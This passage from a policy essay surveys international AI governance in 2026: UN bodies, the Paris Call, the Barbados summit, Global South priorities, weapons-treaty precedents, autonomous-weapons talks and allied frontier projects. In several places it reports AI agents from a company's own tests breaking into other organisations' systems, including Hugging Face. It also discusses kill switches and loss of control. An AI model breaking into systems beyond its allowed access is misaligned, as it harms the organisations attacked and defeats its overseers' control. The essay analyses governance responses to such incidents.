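The Bletchley governments also commissioned a regular review of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers, but the experts had the final say over the content.

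The later hosts gave more attention to investment, public services and access to computing power. This made the summits more relevant to countries that worry more about being left behind than about superintelligence, and it made the texts easier to sign. The French AI safety group CeSIA titled its commentary on the New Delhi summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), because the organisers called their seven themes "chakras".

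The word "safety" returned in November 2026, when it appeared in the titles of the Paris declaration and a UN summit in Barbados. This probably had less to do with the previous three years of diplomacy than with the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Neither body deals with military AI or can write binding rules.

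The panel's 40 members come from all UN regions and serve in a personal capacity, according to CADE (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads the report commissioned at Bletchley, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The membership list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists people from at least six African countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda.

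The UN scientific panel on AI published its 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) highlights the finding that the benefits of AI will not be spread fairly across countries unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. The panel has since published shorter briefs, including one from November that recommends countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

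A government that cannot afford its own testing institute can use the panel's work when it buys AI or negotiates over it. The panel is less likely to change the US government's view of the danger, because the US voted against the panel.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant talks outside the General Assembly, since its members had adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs rather than a negotiated agreement, and its main result so far is that many countries attended. It meets next in New York in 2027.

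### The call for an international AI agency

Norway and Finland's appeal goes further than the UN's existing bodies. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

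The signers did not say what the thresholds would be, who would make testing mandatory, or what the states would do once they convened. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would have to negotiate all of this.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries were European, two were African (Kenya and South Africa) and none were in Latin America or the Caribbean. The United States, China, Britain and France were also missing. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

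*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's history is only partly encouraging. Governments founded it in 1957, but its power to inspect all nuclear material in most countries came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the agreements that followed. That treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections. A similar agency for AI could inspect every data centre in Norway and Kenya while the United States and China decided what to show it.

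In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects that negotiating a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He would rather have the EU and the US enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison. This would probably work faster, but it leaves everything to the governments that already have power over developers, so a bank in Barbados, for example, would still depend on an American prosecutor.

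### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is unusual because governments and frontier developers signed the same text.

Counts of the signers differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese government did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign for the United States.

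The developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise would cover models that a developer never sells, and conditions on sale don't apply to those. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale damage crosses a border. All signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. They also want to make more use of the testing network that the UK coordinates.

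The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that now gives evaluators a few days with a model could keep doing so and still meet the commitment. The signers also agree to share information on incident reports and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

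The French government's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Paris text also sets no common limit on risk. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop if they could not keep a model below a risk threshold they had set themselves. The Paris text requires them to have a way of stopping a model but does not specify when they must use it. It also covers fewer of the large American developers, since Google and Meta signed in Seoul but not in Paris.

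### Guterres's one-year deadline

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. On 23 November Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and help for countries that cannot implement these on their own.

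Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for technology, said before the summit that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. This seems hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models, because an overseer without legal powers would depend on the developers' permission, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

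The case for helping countries build their own institutions is stronger. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer incidents and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most must have none. Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, roughly 1% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. The summit's closing declaration named no donors, and there was no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

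Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. Britain could help because it will chair the G20 in 2027 and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to make AI a main topic there.

### Who negotiated the treaty

Governments wrote most of these texts quickly, and signing was voluntary. The Council of Europe convention, by contrast, is a legally binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states drafted it. Five of the 11 were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and the Holy See. Schwab and colleagues point out that no country in South or Southeast Asia took part.

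Once the convention is in force, a country that did not take part in the negotiations can join only if the Council of Europe invites it and every existing party agrees. Cameroon and Ghana can now follow the committee's work on AI as observers, but they became observers too late to influence the convention's wording.

Joining would also do little about the race. The convention lets governments choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and it does not cover national defence. President Biden's administration signed it in 2024, but no American developer has visibly changed its practice as a result.

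*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that, across international AI governance, countries with money, computing power and technical experts both build the systems and dominate the discussion of how to regulate them. Other countries must then follow rules that fit their problems badly. Inviting them to more meetings would not fully correct this, because a small foreign ministry may have one official to cover AI, trade and telecommunications, while a large company sends a team.

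### What African, Latin American and island states want

The African Union published its AI strategy in July 2024. Its five priorities are using AI for African development, building skills and infrastructure, reducing risks, working with industry, and cooperating with other countries. Okolo and Raji describe how it sorts the risks into four groups:

- **Environmental risks**, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that use scarce water.
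- **Risks from AI systems**, such as bias and poor data protection.
- **Structural risks**, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
- **Risks to African values**, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

None of these is about losing control of a frontier model. That is understandable in Africa, where 37 percent of people use the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide, according to figures Okolo and Raji cite. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, 20 times the UN's target for all developing countries.

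Latin American and Caribbean ministers set out similar concerns in the Santiago Declaration of October 2023. They wanted AI to respect human rights and reflect the region's languages and cultures, and they wanted a regional body to coordinate policy. Many Latin American governments have more experienced regulators than most African ones, so they put more weight on ethics and law. But they too were mainly concerned with how people in their own countries would use AI and be affected by it.

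Small island states have gone further in connecting access with frontier risk. The Bridgetown Call to Action, from the Barbados summit, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wants to make it a condition of sale that a government has a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency.

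A developer could easily refuse to give this switch to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it harder to refuse a standard contract that dozens of governments use. The switch would protect Barbados only against models its own people use. It would not affect an agent attacking from an American data centre, so Barbados would still need somebody in the United States to stop the agent.

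Poorer countries with these priorities can still support a safety agreement, but the priorities affect what would make one worth supporting. A government that doubts it will ever use a frontier model gains little from a shared definition of dangerous capability. It could much more easily justify at home an agreement that offered warnings of cyberattacks, tests in local languages and a guaranteed supply of computing power. Norway and Finland seem to have understood this, because in their appeal they also ask for testing expertise in all regions and warn against widening the gap in access to AI.

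### China's offer and the American refusal

China has built its diplomacy around these demands. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declares that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization gives its members a permanent forum outside the UN.

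For a country like Cameroon this offer is attractive, especially alongside cheap open-weight models. But it gives such countries little influence over Chinese developers. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2024 resolution is binding, and China has not signed Norway and Finland's appeal or the Paris Call. A member of the new organisation may get training and equipment without any right to know what Moonshot or DeepSeek is about to release.

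The American position has changed more. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and every member accepted it. Under Trump, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 and voted against the UN panel in 2026. A week after that vote, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. In a November statement, Trump also opposed any "robust regulation".

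In practice, the United States has not refused completely. It signed the New Delhi declaration, which required nothing difficult of it, sent Bessent to the Paris talks and planned to send a senior diplomat to Barbados. It appears willing to discuss AI with other countries as long as none of them can instruct an American company. A country like Kazakhstan could still lose its place in Pax Silica if it joined China's organisation.

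### Are the texts empty?

CeSIA predicts that companies and governments will neglect, evade or ignore voluntary principles, and wants an agency that can verify compliance with common red lines. Events since the Bletchley summit provide plenty of support for this prediction. For example, developers have moved their safety thresholds, and Anthropic has withheld models from Britain's testers.

Defenders reply that voluntary texts prepare the way for law. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice," in which companies make voluntary commitments, evaluators and standards bodies turn them into shared methods, and customers come to expect compliance. They also cite a Chatham House paper, according to which serious global coordination is possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if there are institutions to build on. On that view, a weak agency with trained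 staff would be worth having now, because governments could strengthen it within weeks of a crisis.

The safety frameworks are the best evidence for this reply. Companies promised them voluntarily in Seoul in 2024. In 2025 the EU's code of practice committed its signatories to such frameworks, and California required them by law for large developers. The EU and California might have done this without the Seoul text, since the leading companies already had frameworks, but the text gave them a model that the industry had accepted.

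Both the EU and California already had legal power over companies that wanted to do business there. No declaration whose signers lacked such power has led to a comparable AI rule. Macron may have had this in mind when he told the Barbados summit that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets. Such a condition could make Google and Meta sign, and Sierra Leone would benefit from any real improvement in safety without having to enforce the condition itself. But the promises would first have to become more specific, because a developer can keep the one on outside testing without changing what it does now.

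## Military AI and the record of weapons treaties

Canada, Norway and Austria have each helped write a treaty against a weapon that the United States and Russia wanted to keep. Campaigners for AI rules often cite such treaties as proof that smaller states can restrain great powers. The three treaties cover mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. A fourth case to compare is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to have nuclear weapons and five kept theirs.

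| Treaty | Who led | Who stayed out | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Canada, Norway, Austria and a coalition of campaigners | US, Russia, China, India | Members destroyed their stocks, and some non-members stopped exporting | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Norway, Ireland, Austria, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru | US, Russia, China, India, Ukraine | Members destroyed their stocks, and the last American manufacturer stopped | One member left in 2025 |
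| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | All nine nuclear-armed states | No country gave up its weapons | In force since 2021 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | US and Soviet Union, developing an Irish idea | India, Pakistan, Israel | Few new states acquired the weapon | Since 1970, with one withdrawal |

### What the treaties changed

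The Mine Ban Treaty followed a failed attempt to get every military power to agree. In 1996 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, accepted only weak limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a full ban without the rest, and they finished within a year. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

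Many of those members had owned mines themselves, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether a treaty can restrain countries that refuse to join. The United States, which never joined, is a better test. It laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty changed what even non-members considered acceptable. The treaty cannot explain all of this restraint, because Congress had stopped mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. American policy also changed with each president. Obama promised in 2014 to follow most of the treaty outside Korea, Trump dropped that promise in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024.

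Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and were out by the end of February 2026. A member can leave six months after giving notice unless it is at war, in which case it has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine was at war and could not leave, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for that. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now has to buy or make new ones.

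The history of cluster munitions is similar. Norway began separate negotiations in 2007 after the CCW had again failed to agree. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, because orders had fallen and the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. But the United States still had old stocks and began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

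The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has had the least effect on the countries it was meant to influence. By October 2025, 74 states had joined, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

The terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suited the strongest powers. Ireland proposed the idea in 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text, because neither wanted more nuclear rivals. The five countries that had already tested a weapon could keep theirs if they promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire one and to accept inspections, in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology.

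Countries that did not want nuclear weapons had little reason to stay out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the low number of nuclear-armed members does not prove that the treaty worked. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for governments' earlier preferences and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons.

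The nuclear powers have met their own obligations much less fully. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without consensus, as the previous two had. That October a UN committee voted 150 to 7 to call on the nuclear powers to fully implement their obligations, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. China and Russia voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

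### Stigma and legal force

A treaty binds only the states that join it. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and objects when UN resolutions call on it to do so. *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) cites the principle that states must freely consent to a treaty. If a non-member changes its conduct anyway, it must be doing so for reasons other than legal duty, such as stigma, cost or pressure from allies.

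India accepts some limits on mines under treaty and others by choice. It stopped making mines that metal detectors cannot find, because a CCW protocol it has joined requires this. It has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty but has suspended exports of anti-personnel mines anyway (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)*, 2025). No treaty requires it to continue the suspension. India still keeps anti-personnel mines and says it will need an effective and affordable alternative before it can give them up.

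Votes in the UN General Assembly roughly indicate how much stigma each weapon carries. In 2025, 159 countries voted for a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, 19 abstained, and only Russia voted against. In 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed the Convention on Cluster Munitions by 139 votes to 1, with 38 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. Russia again cast the only vote against. But 45 countries voted against the nuclear ban in 2025. Most governments that keep mines or cluster munitions would apparently rather abstain than defend them in public, whereas governments that rely on nuclear weapons are willing to say that they do.

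Stigma seems to have restrained non-members mainly when they could do without the weapon. The United States had little need for new minefields in the 1990s, and Finland gave up its mines when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. Once the danger returned, stigma and a legal duty that states could end with six months' notice did not prevent the five withdrawals.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

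Governments are discussing autonomous weapons in the same forum where the talks on mines and cluster munitions failed. Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers to its target is not autonomous in this sense, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

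The CCW dates from 1980, and all 128 parties must agree before it can adopt anything. This has worked at least once for a new technology. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had come to depend on them. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined that ban later. It may already be too late to do the same for autonomous weapons. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, and Ukrainian companies are developing autonomous swarms, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

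In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to write the elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On behalf of the African countries, Algeria called for binding rules.

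The experts made concessions to adopt a final text in September 2026. During one meeting in Geneva, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reported. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress governments had made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

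The parties then met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, while the United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding text. More than 100 countries wanted new law. According to RBC-Ukraine, delegates told The Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept.

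Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were also obstacles. By the same account, they preferred a non-binding agreement, while China, Iran and Ukraine were open to a binding one. Yet France was one of 50 countries that in October called human control over the use of force urgent, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. A government can evidently want human control without wanting a treaty that requires it. Several AI middle powers have large arms industries and side with the great powers on this subject.

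The parties gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the extension "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well countries follow the existing rules.

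Since the experts still need consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding treaty again in 2028. The governments that want one could instead negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did, or use a UN conference that votes by majority, as with the nuclear ban. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty points out that governments have negotiated such treaties within 15 months. Judging by the record on mines, members would obey the treaty until they felt threatened, and the weapon's main developers would stay out.

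Some countries already look likely to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty, abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2024, and so did Ukraine (full roll call in UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Cheap drones that work when the enemy jams their radio link are very useful to a country that expects a Russian invasion.

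### How the great powers voted

Austria and its partners have proposed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The disarmament committee votes first, and the full General Assembly usually confirms the result in December.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164, 5, 8 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
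| 2024, Assembly | 166, 3, 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025, Assembly | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For (in committee) |
| 2026, committee | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Abstained | Not against |

Support has hardly changed in four years, but the United States and India have moved in opposite directions. India said it abstained because it wants the CCW to remain the place for these talks (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)*, 2024). The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its work and no longer arranged separate consultations in New York (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). India voted for it and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, so the sponsors won India's vote partly by asking for less. India may not have moved closer to a treaty, since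 it has generally preferred flexible, voluntary commitments (Pradhan, *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, 2025).

The same softening did not keep American support after the presidency changed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes how the Trump administration also turned against a broader resolution on military AI that the United States had supported in 2024. American delegates warned of a regime for "centralized control over a critical technology", although the resolution mainly arranged a three-day exchange of views.

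Russia called the aim of the 2024 text unacceptable in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). China has abstained every time. It says it will support a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", which an analyst quoted by Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity. China loses nothing by abstaining as long as Russia and the United States are blocking the treaty.

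Another vote in 2025 suggests that a great power may accept a limit but still refuse to let the UN set it. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems for nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Yet a year earlier, President Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The change of president may partly explain the American vote, but Britain and France had also publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons before they voted no.

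### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a gentler approach than a ban. In February 2023 they held a summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed a short call to action that asked armed forces to use AI responsibly and in line with international law. The organisers had not invited Russia. At the summit, the United States also presented its own voluntary declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries later endorsed.

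The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint", which said that people should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Around 60 countries signed, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed, and the United States and China declined. The signers included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind its adversaries.

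The summits lost the support of a great power each time the text became more specific, though three summits are too few to establish a trend, and the American refusal in 2026 fits Trump's opposition to nearly all international rules on AI. The countries that still agree mostly fight alongside one another. Their agreement could be useful if they put the same requirements for human control into their contracts to buy weapons. American arms companies sell to many of them and might then build the controls in, much as an AI developer might follow European rules everywhere.

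### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

On 19 November 2026, while the Geneva conference was still in session, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

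Bessent did not make clear whether the two governments had agreed on a written mechanism for carrying this out, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. This account is compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer, and "under human control" does not necessarily refer to weapons. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

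Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was firmer, although it had no inspections either. It concerned one decision that is easy to identify, and China's official summary of the meeting echoed the White House's statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. By contrast, "major military actions" could exclude a drone that kills three people, or even a thousand such drones if each attack counts separately. A human might also be "involved" merely by switching the system on.

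Both governments had delegations in Geneva that week and could have written the agreement into the conference's decision, but it contains no such commitment. The American delegation mentioned the Shenzhen talks about human control but still opposed binding rules. Seven weeks earlier, the US defence secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

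The agreement may still have some value. Neither leader wants two automated systems to start a war by misreading each other, and a private understanding could lead officers on both sides to check before they respond. But other countries can hardly hold either government to an agreement known mainly from a television interview.

### What carries over to frontier models

Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers blow them up, but when a developer deletes an AI model, a copy may survive on another drive. Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate, because the same model can plan a delivery route or an air raid. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could verify a limit only by looking deep into a country's military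 and commercial secrets. Plans for verifying AI limits therefore focus on chips, which are physical objects.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI systems recognisable, for instance through special hardware or verifiable watermarks, instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards, and companies would join to keep government customers. Countries without frontier capability could strengthen the scheme by buying only from members. But it would do little about loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company's own tests, and marking them as civilian would not have stopped them.

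A ban on a whole class of frontier models would also be much harder to pass than a ban on a weapon. Few voters noticed when Norway gave up cluster munitions, but more than a billion people use AI, and many would object to losing it. Commercial use does give other countries some leverage, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell to people and companies in nearly every country, and those customers could withhold their purchases. Norway had no such leverage over Russia's mine factories because it never bought from them. Textron's decision suggests that a company may give up a product when buyers turn away from it, even though its own government has not joined the treaty.

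The best reason to expect more from treaties on AI than from those on mines is that AI also endangers those who develop it. A minefield mostly endangers people on the other side of it, or those who farm there later, while a superintelligent system that escaped human control would threaten Americans and Chinese as much as anyone else. Miailhe makes a version of this argument in The Korea Times, using the ozone layer as a precedent. In 1985 governments signed a convention that set shared definitions and created a forum to compare data, but put no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Weeks later, scientists published the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer. About two years after that, governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

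The comparison with ozone is encouraging, but restraint was easier there than it would be for AI. Chemical companies could develop substitutes and keep selling refrigerants, while no safe substitute for superintelligence would bring the same military advantage. Scientists could also measure the ozone hole, and few governments disputed the measurements for long. The incidents of summer 2026 are much weaker evidence that a future AI system would permanently escape control.

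Shared danger has failed to restrain governments before. Landmines can injure the soldiers who lay them, and in 1996 fifteen retired American commanders publicly supported a ban, but the United States did not sign the treaty that banned them. Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because an escaped germ can kill people in the country that made it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the programme continued for another decade.

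A shared danger brought the superpowers together in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty restricted other countries much more than it restricted them. Washington and Beijing could do the same with AI, agreeing to prevent other countries from acquiring dangerous models and large chip clusters while their own companies kept developing AI. Countries without frontier capability would still gain something, because fewer developers means fewer chances of an accident, but the agreement would not end the race to dominance.

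Countries without frontier AI could ask for better terms than the countries without nuclear weapons got. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no deadline for disarmament, but it had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons got some promises in return, but could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. An AI agreement that members had to renew every five years would let countries like Brazil and Kenya refuse to renew it until American and Chinese data centres were open to the same inspections as their own.

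## Joint models, adoption and defence as alternatives

Treaties, market rules and testing are all meant to change what American and Chinese developers do. A government that doubts it can do so could instead spend its money on building a frontier model with its allies, getting more benefit from the models that others build, or protecting its people against those who misuse AI.

### From a research club to a $500 billion project

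The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, wants the EU to start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that members fund joint research into new ways of building AI, share computing power, and offer the results to poorer countries that now choose between American and Chinese systems. The research is a bet on finding a cheaper route to the frontier than the one American companies are taking. To share computing power, the EU could, for example, let Canadian developers use its planned gigafactories in return for money and access to Canadian machines.

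Leicht considers this a long shot, because a developer with far more chips and researchers would probably find the cheaper route first. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) therefore prices an allied project that copies the methods of the American companies. It comes to about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
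| Payments and subsidies to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht presents these as guesses, and some of them are inconsistent. The salaries suggested for 150 senior researchers come to less than $5 billion over four years, while the estimate allows $10 billion. But chips and data centres account for more than half of the total, so mistakes in the smaller items matter little.

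Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, are more optimistic. They think a coalition could reach the frontier with infrastructure worth tens of billions of dollars, and project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of AI chips $20.6 billion. Much of the difference arises because these figures leave out the other chips a developer needs for experiments, failed runs and its own AI agents. They also acknowledge that a leading company may carry out several such projects a year. They hope that clever design will save money, as it did for DeepSeek, but Leicht objects that the famously low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run.

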